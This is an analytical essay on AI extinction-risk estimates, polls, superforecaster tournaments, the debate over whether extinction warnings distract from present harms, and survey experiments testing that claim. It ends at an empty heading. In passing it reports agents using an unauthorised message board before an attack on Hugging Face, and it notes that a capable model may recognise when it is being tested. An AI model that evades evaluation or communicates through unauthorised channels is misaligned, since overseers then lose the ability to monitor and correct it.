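The second question should not have received the higher estimate, because it describes a narrower event, which can't be more likely than the broader one. Losing control of AI is only one way in which advances in AI could end humanity. Someone could also use an obedient model to make a virus. Each researcher saw only one version, so no one gave contradictory answers, but the same survey supplied both a 5% headline and a 10% headline. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, more than chance would usually produce, and the medians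 in 2022 were also 5% and 10%. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

Estimates also change as people repeat them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes him correctly but then restates the claim as a chance of destruction by 2030, about six years too early. Hubinger's claim is also much stronger than the researchers' median of 10%, because he was talking about everyone dying by a fixed date.

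The results may also be skewed by who chooses to answer. Only 15% of those invited in 2023 responded. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried had been less likely to open the survey. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10% replied. Among those who replied, 51% put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. If only 30% of those who didn't reply would have said the same, the share among everyone contacted would be about 32%, and the median estimate would be below 10%.

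Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" for granted, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Refusals like his could make researchers look more worried than they are, but the survey may also be biased in the other direction. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less, and some of these researchers are very worried. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss in video interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research collected. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* says Palisade found its speakers through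 its own contacts, so the interviews can't show what most staff think.

Who takes part in a survey can affect the results more than any other factor. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending a talk at Harvard about AI and extinction, who are not typical of other groups. Their median answer before the talk was in the range of 40 to 60%.

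### Specialists and superforecasters

Researchers who build AI aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects, so the Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records at predicting elections, wars and similar events. In its 2022 tournament, participants spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, but the two groups moved only slightly closer. The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

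News reports often give just one of these numbers. IDM puts the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI "near 3 per cent", which leaves out the superforecasters' estimate. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, are close to the specialists' figure. In March 2026, Metaculus users' mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points, according to an updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

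Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to adopt the specialists' view of extinction, which also depends on what such AI would do. The institute found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the questions that had come due. It also found that people who had forecast well were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the rest.

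More recent work includes harms that people could observe well before 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts give a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. The outcome in 2040 won't show whether 25% was a good estimate, because it is a single case, and the forecast can't be tested if AI progresses slowly.

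A percentage from this kind of panel may not be a probability. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's reports presented a 23% figure from its expert panel as the chance that a scenario of rapid progress would happen. The average expert had actually predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched events. The institute corrected the report after readers complained, according to comments on its post *Introducing LEAP*.

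### Why experts disagree

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks it is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to learn why their views differ so much. The experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. Many were also unfamiliar with the basic arguments, and only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with these ideas.

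That could mean that people start to worry once they understand the arguments. It could equally mean that people who already worry read about the arguments, while others find the subject too silly to look into. We can't distinguish these explanations using a survey taken at one moment. Thorstad, for one, knows the arguments very well and still rejects them.

*Why They Disagree*, by Koçak, Puranam and Truong, first posted in December 2025 and later revised, draws on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. Language models broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises, and sorted the premises into definitions, present facts, forecasts, causes and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists on the same subject and looked for premises that couldn't both be true. Some of these conflicts would disappear if the two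 sides settled another one first. The researchers called the rest *roots*.

On existential risk, about 40% of the roots of disagreement concerned causes, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts, and 11% values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one. In the debate about jobs, nearly half of the roots concerned forecasts. In arguments about AI companions, guests often disagreed about what counts as a real relationship and whether an artificial one is worth having, questions that better forecasts won't settle.

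Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and the figures describe what they said, which may differ from what persuaded them. But two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found none that were invented. The main result agrees with an earlier project in which worried and sceptical forecasters spent months examining each other's reasons. Those forecasters also disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, and their views hardly converged.

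### What the public says

Members of the public rate the risk that AI will destroy humanity much higher than most experts do. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said this was somewhat or very likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that 63% expected AI to become too advanced for humans to control, while 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These answers are consistent, since people can find a thing both useful and dangerous, as they do with cars.

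A Politico poll in mid-September 2026, shortly after Hubinger's warning made the news, offered more choices. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* gives the American answers on whether AI will destroy humanity:

| Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 17% |
| A significant risk | 20% |
| A moderate risk | 26% |
| A very small risk | 15% |
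| No risk | 7% |

A newspaper could report from these figures that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk, or that only 37% see a significant one. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) counted everyone who saw at least a moderate risk, about two-thirds of respondents in a poll from the same month. Comparing these results with the 53% of 2025 doesn't show that fear had risen, because someone who sees a "moderate risk" of extinction may well not think it "somewhat likely".

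Polls about present harms usually measure how worried people are, rather than how likely they think the harm is. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 66% of American adults and 70% of AI experts were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of both groups were highly concerned about biased decisions. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compared the public with people who work on AI and also found inaccurate information among the most pressing concerns. In its samples, 10% of the public and 33% of practitioners took a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 17% of the public and 56% of experts in Pew's survey. Experts were more favourable than the public in both surveys, though the levels differed a lot.

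These polls show that many people have both worries. They can't show which worry is greater, because the 53% who think a disaster is likely were asked about likelihood, while the 55% who are highly concerned about bias were asked about their level of concern.

### Concern and salience

*Concern* is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue. *Salience* is how highly they rank it among all issues. Gallup measures salience by asking Americans to name the country's most important problem, without suggesting answers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup figures in which about half a percent of respondents name AI or advancing technology. They suspect that most of these respondents are thinking of something ordinary, such as a data centre being built nearby.

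In a poll of 1,000 people, half a percent is five people. Chance alone could make it two or eight the next month, so the Gallup question can't detect small changes in how much people care about AI. It is still good evidence that very few people put AI first. Someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity can still put the cost of living first, perhaps because the rent is due this month, or because telling a pollster "somewhat likely" doesn't commit them to anything.

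Something similar seems to happen among experts. Portfolio reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with half of AI Impacts' respondents giving extinction or disempowerment a chance of 10% or more. The samples differ, and a researcher can take a 10% risk seriously while worrying more about something she expects next year.

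Neither number measures what voters want politicians to do. Even the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey were split on how fast AI should develop over the next five years. About 34% felt most optimistic about slower progress and 34% about faster progress, while 29% preferred the current speed. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. Opinion may have changed, or the new survey may have asked different people a different question.

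### What a median of opinions is evidence of

ProPublica counted people when it reported that 63% of the black defendants COMPAS flagged had a new arrest, and anyone with the records could repeat the count. The 10% in AI Impacts' survey is the median opinion among those who answered one wording of one question. Neither that figure nor Musk's 10 to 20% comes from a count, because there are no past cases to count.

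The median is good evidence of what researchers think. It shows that more than a few cranks and salesmen take extinction seriously, and the spread of answers shows that experts disagree about it. The median is weaker evidence about the danger itself. Researchers' judgement carries some weight because they know far more than most people about how AI works, but they have no record of being right about events of this kind.

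Asking more of them helps less than one might expect, because they have read the same books and heard the same arguments. Suppose that *n* people give estimates and that ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the purpose of averaging, they are worth only this many independent people:

**n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)**

If the 1,489 answers that AI Impacts pooled for its three extinction questions in 2024 had a correlation of just 0.1 with one another, they would be about as informative as ten independent answers. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be zero.

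*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question and got the same 10% as the researchers gave. The paper warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements, since they probably echo published polls of experts. Treating them as additional evidence would therefore mostly count the original survey twice.

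## The argument that superintelligence fears distract from present harms

Many people in those polls worried about both extinction and present harms. Critics of the extinction warnings doubt that governments, funders and newspapers can attend to both, because their time and money are limited. The *distraction hypothesis* is the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to present harm. Its supporters often add that talk of extinction benefits AI companies, and that a speculative danger deserves less weight than a documented one. Each claim could be true even if the others were false, and each needs different evidence.

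### Ten years of the argument

In June 2016, Kate Crawford complained in the New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* that warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and "spawned a multitude of conferences", while companies built sexism and racism into software already in use. She attributed this focus to the affluent white men who dominate the debate. A machine predator may be the biggest risk for them, she argued, but "for those who already face marginalization or bias, the threats are here" (quoted in Undark). That might explain why such men fear superintelligence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

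That October she made a more detailed case in *Nature* with the law professor Ryan Calo. Crawford and Calo had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI, and they warned that hospitals and courts were using AI systems without an agreed way to measure their long-term effects. One program was mostly good at predicting which pneumonia patients would develop complications, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home. The hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care, so the training records rarely showed them needing more treatment. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for research that would catch such mistakes, and objected that thought experiments dominated public debate instead. They criticised the focus on robot takeovers and also on whom a driverless car should choose to kill, a question that leaves out whether the money spent on such cars would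 do more good in public transport.

The dispute intensified in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that Musk signed. The institute asked laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It warned about losing control of civilisation, but also about propaganda and the automation of jobs.

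The letter's first reference was a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. In a reply published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023), the four objected that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

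"None" was too strong. The letter doesn't mention exploited workers, but it does call for outside audits, liability for harm, and watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic, and the four agreed with the watermarks. Their better point was that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the machine sound responsible, when the people who build it are accountable. A reader who worries about AI in those terms might never think of suing anyone.

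Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised the letter in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil. They accepted that somebody should think about AI's long-term effects, but complained that "sci-fi worries have sucked up the oxygen".

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and more than 350 others. Unlike the pause letter, the statement mentioned no present harms.

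*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of the reactions to the statement. Calo answered that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by speeding up problems such as inequality and the decline of reliable information. The computer scientist Mark Riedl pointed out that research money and attention are limited. The AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suspected that its real purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act.

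*Nature* also made this argument that June, in an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial, as quoted in the philosopher Huw Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024), compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and claimed that the spectre of an all-powerful machine is useful to technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

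AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns on automated decisions, made a different argument two years later. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) said that they take long-term risks seriously, but they objected to multiplying a small chance of extinction by all future generations and concluding that nothing in the present matters as much. If they are right, this method of setting priorities necessarily takes attention away from present harms.

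Critics made the argument again in September 2026, when a young researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Prospect quoted Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, as saying that rules built around "a future fantasy" would mean giving up on governing the technology we have. Bender complained in the same article that journalists treated people in the industry as the experts and its critics as an afterthought.

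### Does one worry take attention from the other?

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument as two premises and a conclusion.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate debates about policy while calling for self-regulation.
   - AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
   - Political leaders aim their laws at future AI.
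2. If talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from dealing with that harm.

Nearly all of this argument is empirical. For each effect in the first premise, we would need to know whether it happens and whether talk of extinction causes it. The second premise, that these changes leave less time or money for present harms, is also a claim about cause and effect. The argument makes a moral judgement only when a critic concludes that people should talk about extinction less. That conclusion needs a further premise, that the attention would do more good if it went to present harms.

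Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have dominated policy debates in many industries that nobody considered an existential threat. When Google's image generator produced historically false pictures in early 2024, its chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline, rather than shifting attention to future risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

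These are only examples, and some are weaker than they look. Newsom's veto shows that the people worried about catastrophe lost, but California's legislators had already spent months on the bill, and the critics complain about lost time. One of the paper's authors also works for the institute that published the pause letter. Still, the critics have mostly asserted that talk of extinction diverts attention, without offering better evidence than these examples.

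The best argument for this view is that attention is limited. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that governments pass only so many laws a year, that researchers can't consider every danger, and that people copy each other in deciding what to worry about. How much this matters depends on whose attention it is. A reader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten contrasted the floor of Congress, where time spent on one bill is taken from another, with stoned philosophy students in a stairwell at 3 a.m., who can worry about as many things as they like.

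Even in Congress, the distraction effect is limited. If extinction risk took up 2% of a legislature's time, dropping the subject would free only that 2%. The distraction hypothesis also holds only if legislators would spend the freed time on present AI harms such as biased software, and they might spend it on farm subsidies instead.

Krakovna (2018), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* that the two kinds of work drew on growing pools of money that hardly overlapped. She argued that much of the funding for work on the safety of advanced AI came from donors such as Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy, who would be unlikely to pay for safety work that didn't also apply to advanced systems. She thought there was little overlap among researchers either, since someone who cares mainly about social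 justice is more likely to study bias than superintelligence. But she considered news coverage of advanced AI so alarmist that she would have been "very happy" if the media had stopped writing about superintelligence altogether.

Her reply applies to Musk's money but not to taxpayers' money. Loi and colleagues mention the Alignment Project, a British research fund that governments, companies and philanthropists support. A government that pays for research on controlling future systems could have spent the money on auditing its own welfare software.

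Concern about one kind of risk might also increase concern about the other, because someone who hears that AI is dangerous in one way may more readily believe that it is dangerous in another. Richards and colleagues allow that talk of rogue superintelligence draws politicians' attention to AI safety, but fear that it may backfire. Narayanan has since said that he was wrong about distraction. He thinks that people worried about safety and people worried about ethics have benefited from each other's campaigns since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, even though they have generally been unwilling to cooperate. Researchers can test some of these claims with survey experiments and counts of grants, articles and laws.

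### Does talk of extinction serve AI companies?

Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which appeals to investors. An executive who gives the warning may also get a say in writing the rules. Loi and colleagues point out that the warning costs the company little, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. By contrast, a law that made the company pay for the harm done by a discriminatory hiring tool would cost it money next year.

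Those are plausible motives, but companies' behaviour only partly fits them. Altman and Hassabis signed the extinction statement, but so did Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, and many academics with nothing to sell. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, presumably because frightened customers and regulators are bad for business.

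Some people at technology companies make the distraction argument themselves. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who wrote the essay with Richards, is a vice president at Google. When Nick Clegg was Meta's president of global affairs, in charge of its relations with governments, he said that current problems with AI deserve our full attention. It would be strange for him to want less talk of extinction if such talk were simply good for sales.

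A better test is how companies respond when a legislature acts on the warnings. OpenAI opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed, although Altman had signed the extinction statement the year before. This supports the suspicion that companies find it easy to give warnings until the warnings lead to obligations. It also suggests that warnings are a clumsy way to avoid regulation, since they helped produce a bill OpenAI didn't want.

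As with Musk, a profit motive is a good reason to ask people without shares in the companies about the danger, but it isn't evidence that the danger is any smaller.

### How much weight a speculative danger deserves

*Nature*'s editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of "actual risks", which seems to treat a risk as actual only once it has caused harm. Price replies that in safety engineering, the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals check many patients with chest pain for a heart attack, even though they know most aren't having one, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

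His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned the day before its launch in January 1986 that cold weather could make the seals on its rockets fail. Managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about 1 in 100. For a technology that could kill everybody, Price suggests a very crude upper limit of about 1 in 10 million, which is the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight.

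Price is right that a critic who wants to dismiss the danger altogether must be extremely confident, and that *Nature*'s editors gave no grounds for such confidence. But his rule only justifies investigating a danger, which usually takes few resources. A hospital can tolerate false alarms about chest pain because the tests cost little. A worldwide halt to AI research would mean giving up a great deal, and we can't use the rule to decide whether it would be worth it.

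Richards and colleagues don't want research on extinction to stop either, but they object to making extinction a global priority. They compare it to an asteroid strike, which could also destroy humanity but gets little money because it is so unlikely. The comparison supports Price's position at least as well, because astronomers know that a very large asteroid is unlikely to hit us soon because they were funded to search and have found most of the big ones. The disagreement between Price and Richards is therefore mostly about how much effort the danger deserves.

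### Weighing the two by expected value

Economists often compare such choices by *expected value*, multiplying each outcome by its probability. Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend and, for simplicity, measures every harm in lives. Suppose also that present AI harms will be equivalent to 100,000 deaths, and that there is a 1% chance AI will kill all 8 billion people. The expected toll of extinction is then 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million deaths, which is 800 times the toll of present harms.

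It is tempting to stop there, but the foundation can't remove the whole of either danger. It needs to know how much difference its own money would make:

**Expected lives saved = reduction in the probability of extinction × number of lives at stake**

Now suppose $10 million would reduce present harms by 1%, saving 1,000 lives. Whether spending it on extinction risk would do better depends on how much it would reduce that risk.

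| Change in the risk of extinction from $10 million | Expected lives saved | Compared with 1,000 lives saved from present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 80 times better |
| Falls by 1 in 8 million | 1,000 | Equal |
| Falls by 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 125 times worse |
| Rises by 1 in 1 billion | −8 | Harmful |

The table does not include the 1% risk of extinction. Raising that risk to 10% would change the answer only if the larger risk were also easier to reduce, as it would be if each grant removed a fixed share of it. Two people can therefore agree about how likely extinction is and disagree about where the money should go, or the reverse.

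The table also shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Raji and Buolamwini could measure how far the error rates of face-analysis programs fell after an audit. Nobody can tell whether a grant for research on superintelligence reduced the risk by 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion, and those two figures lead to opposite conclusions about where the money should go. The first few grants in a neglected field often do more good than the thousandth, so a sensible funder would divide the budget between the two causes until another dollar did about as much good in either.

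#### Vast populations and tiny probabilities

So far this section has counted only people alive today. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom counted future people too. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10 million billion (10^16) more lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Counting lives this way would change the bottom two rows of the table above from 8 lives to 10 million, and present harms would seem negligible by comparison.

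Loi and colleagues reject this reasoning. It belongs to *longtermism*, which in its strong form holds that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They say that the probabilities come from polls of experts and only look precise, and that no benefit elsewhere, however large, can outweigh a violation of someone's rights. They do accept that future people matter.

Their complaint about probabilities goes too far. They say that expected-value reasoning ideally uses frequencies, as with coin flips, but the standard theory since the 1950s also covers personal judgements. People have to rely on those whenever they decide about something new. NASA, for example, had no long record of launches in freezing weather. The objection about rights is more serious, but it doesn't favour present harms as clearly as they suggest, because killing everyone would violate rights too.

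The most damaging problem is that a tiny change in an estimate can reverse the answer. Suppose a grant lowers the risk of extinction by 3 in a trillion because it trains safety researchers, and raises it by 2 in a trillion because some of them go on to build more powerful AI. With 10^16 lives at stake, the grant saves 10,000 lives on balance. If the second figure is 4 in a trillion, it loses 10,000. No evidence could distinguish 2 in a trillion from 4, yet the difference decides whether the grant is ten times better than work on present harms or a disaster. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, neither figure matters, because the grant changes the expected number of deaths by less than a hundredth of a life.

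The worry behind this example is plausible. Musk helped found OpenAI to make AI safer, and he now says it sped up AI development.

The vast number of possible future people also isn't a reason to prioritise superintelligence over other problems. Loi and colleagues describe how human rights violations could weaken democracies, which would then fail to cooperate against threats to everyone's survival. They consider this route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but acknowledge that it needs more research. If a grant to protect people from unlawful automated decisions lowered the chance of collapse by even 1 in a trillion, it too would save an expected 10,000 future lives. With a large enough future population, nearly everything has enormous expected value, so the calculation no longer helps anyone choose.

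Richards and colleagues compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs everything else. In a related problem, which philosophers call *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. However little you believe him, he can name a reward big enough to make the deal look good. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

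That is true of the total risk but not necessarily of the difference one grant makes, which is what matters in the table. But a small difference isn't always a Pascal's mugging. If a thousand grants together would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, each would reduce it by only 1 in 100,000 on average, yet funding them all could be sensible. The objection is stronger when even the whole programme would have only a tiny chance of helping.

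Rejecting longtermism therefore does not refute the case for worrying about extinction. The first table ignores future generations, and work to prevent extinction still comes out ahead if $10 million can lower the risk by more than 1 in 8 million. The comparison depends on whether it can, and neither side has a good way to answer that.

### Proposals for common ground

The two sides may be able to agree on what to do even if they can't agree on priorities. Baum wanted to unite everyone who cares about AI's effects on society. Sætra and Danaher suggest that both sides borrow the methods companies use to manage risk. A chemical company might face both the risk of a spill this month and the risk that its whole business will become impossible in twenty years. If two executives each raised one of these dangers at a meeting, nobody would accuse either of them of creating a distraction. The company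 would judge how likely each danger is, how bad it would be and how much better it could be controlled, and respond in proportion.

A shared chart of risks would not settle much by itself, because the camps would place extinction differently on it. But the expected-value comparison depends largely on how much better a danger could be controlled, and that question rarely comes up in open letters. Sætra and Danaher also admit that some critics won't take part. Bender says that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those concerned with real harms, and Gebru links longtermism to eugenics. Such critics think that even treating extinction as one risk among others concedes too much.

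According to Sætra and Danaher, the policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose only that the camps cooperate on a few measures both want, such as audits of algorithms and limits on military AI, without having to agree about why. That seems more realistic than a reconciliation. The Future of Life Institute asked in 2023 for audits, certification and liability, and DAIR asked for companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do, while the two were accusing or ignoring each other.

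| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Auditors find programs that make more errors for some groups | Testers look for dangerous abilities before release | A capable model may recognise the test |
| Incident reporting | Regulators learn which products hurt people | Investigators learn from near misses | Companies have reasons to keep quiet |
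| Liability | Victims get compensation, and carelessness costs money | Developers pay for smaller failures before a large one | Nobody can sue after an extinction |

Incident reporting may be the easiest of these to share. OpenAI's staff saw agents using an unauthorised message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the company had been required to tell an outside body, someone might have asked why the tests were still running. The same body could take reports of wrongful arrests and of chatbots that encourage suicide, as long as it kept the categories separate and didn't count warnings as harms.

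Liability does more to deter present harms than catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, though no insurer could cover the worst cases. Ordinary liability works much better for a biased hiring tool, because the company can easily pay the damages.

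The camps want opposite things on some policies, such as whether to release models openly. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on open release make sense to someone who fears an AI beyond human control, but could hinder efforts to make AI more transparent and to prevent monopolies. An auditor looking for bias would want many people to have access to the model, while someone worried about a takeover or a home-made virus would want very few to have it.

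## Survey experiments on whether extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms

For years, the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms rested mostly on examples. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested part of it in 2024 by showing people alarming headlines and asking what else worried them. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. With one exception, the evidence mostly supports the conclusion in the title.

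### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same throughout.

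Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

Participants in Study 1 rated AI's *capability*, meaning how likely it was to cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they asked separately about *likelihood* (would it happen within ten years?) and *impact* (how significant would it be if it did?). They used all three questions in Study 3. These are the main differences between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read nothing:

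| What participants rated | Study | Difference | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| Capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
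| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines slightly increased how capable people thought AI was of causing existential harm. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. In Study 3, participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones whatever they had read, and thought AI was more capable of causing present harms.

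Respondents rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. This is odd if we take the question literally, since human extinction would be far worse than biased hiring. Part of the reason may be that a ten-point scale can't show how large the difference is. Someone who rates job losses an 8 can rate extinction only two points higher.

### A fall in the rated impact of present harms

One result favours the distraction hypothesis. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. The last column of the table helps show whether this result is credible.

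A p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as evidence of an effect, so a team that tests 69 effects that don't exist should expect three or four false alarms. To correct for this, researchers adjust p-values upward when they test more hypotheses. The simplest and strictest method multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, so 0.002 becomes 0.054 in a study with 27 hypotheses, such as Study 2.

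The adjusted p-value for the fall in rated impact is 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between 0.049 and 0.051 is unimportant, so Study 2 on its own is fairly good evidence that extinction headlines made present harms seem less serious. The adjustment also protects only against false positives, and it makes real effects easier to miss. This matters when the main finding is that there is no effect.

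Study 3 is a better reason for doubt. It had more participants, and they rated impact slightly higher after the extinction headlines. The 95% confidence interval implied by the published figures runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in Study 2. But the two studies differed. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and every participant rated one present harm chosen at random. Participants in Study 3 were American and rated all of the harms. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could be due to chance.

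Hoes and Gilardi give seven estimates of how extinction headlines affected ratings of present harms, including one on a ten-point capability scale that the table omits. Six are increases and one is a decrease. Only the increase of 0.18 in Study 1 is clearly still statistically significant after adjustment. If anything, this looks like the spillover some people expected, in which hearing about one danger of AI makes the others more believable.

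In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further, saying of the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones that it "simply is not true". Hoes's data support her claim but not the stronger one.

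### Stubborn opinions and longer warnings

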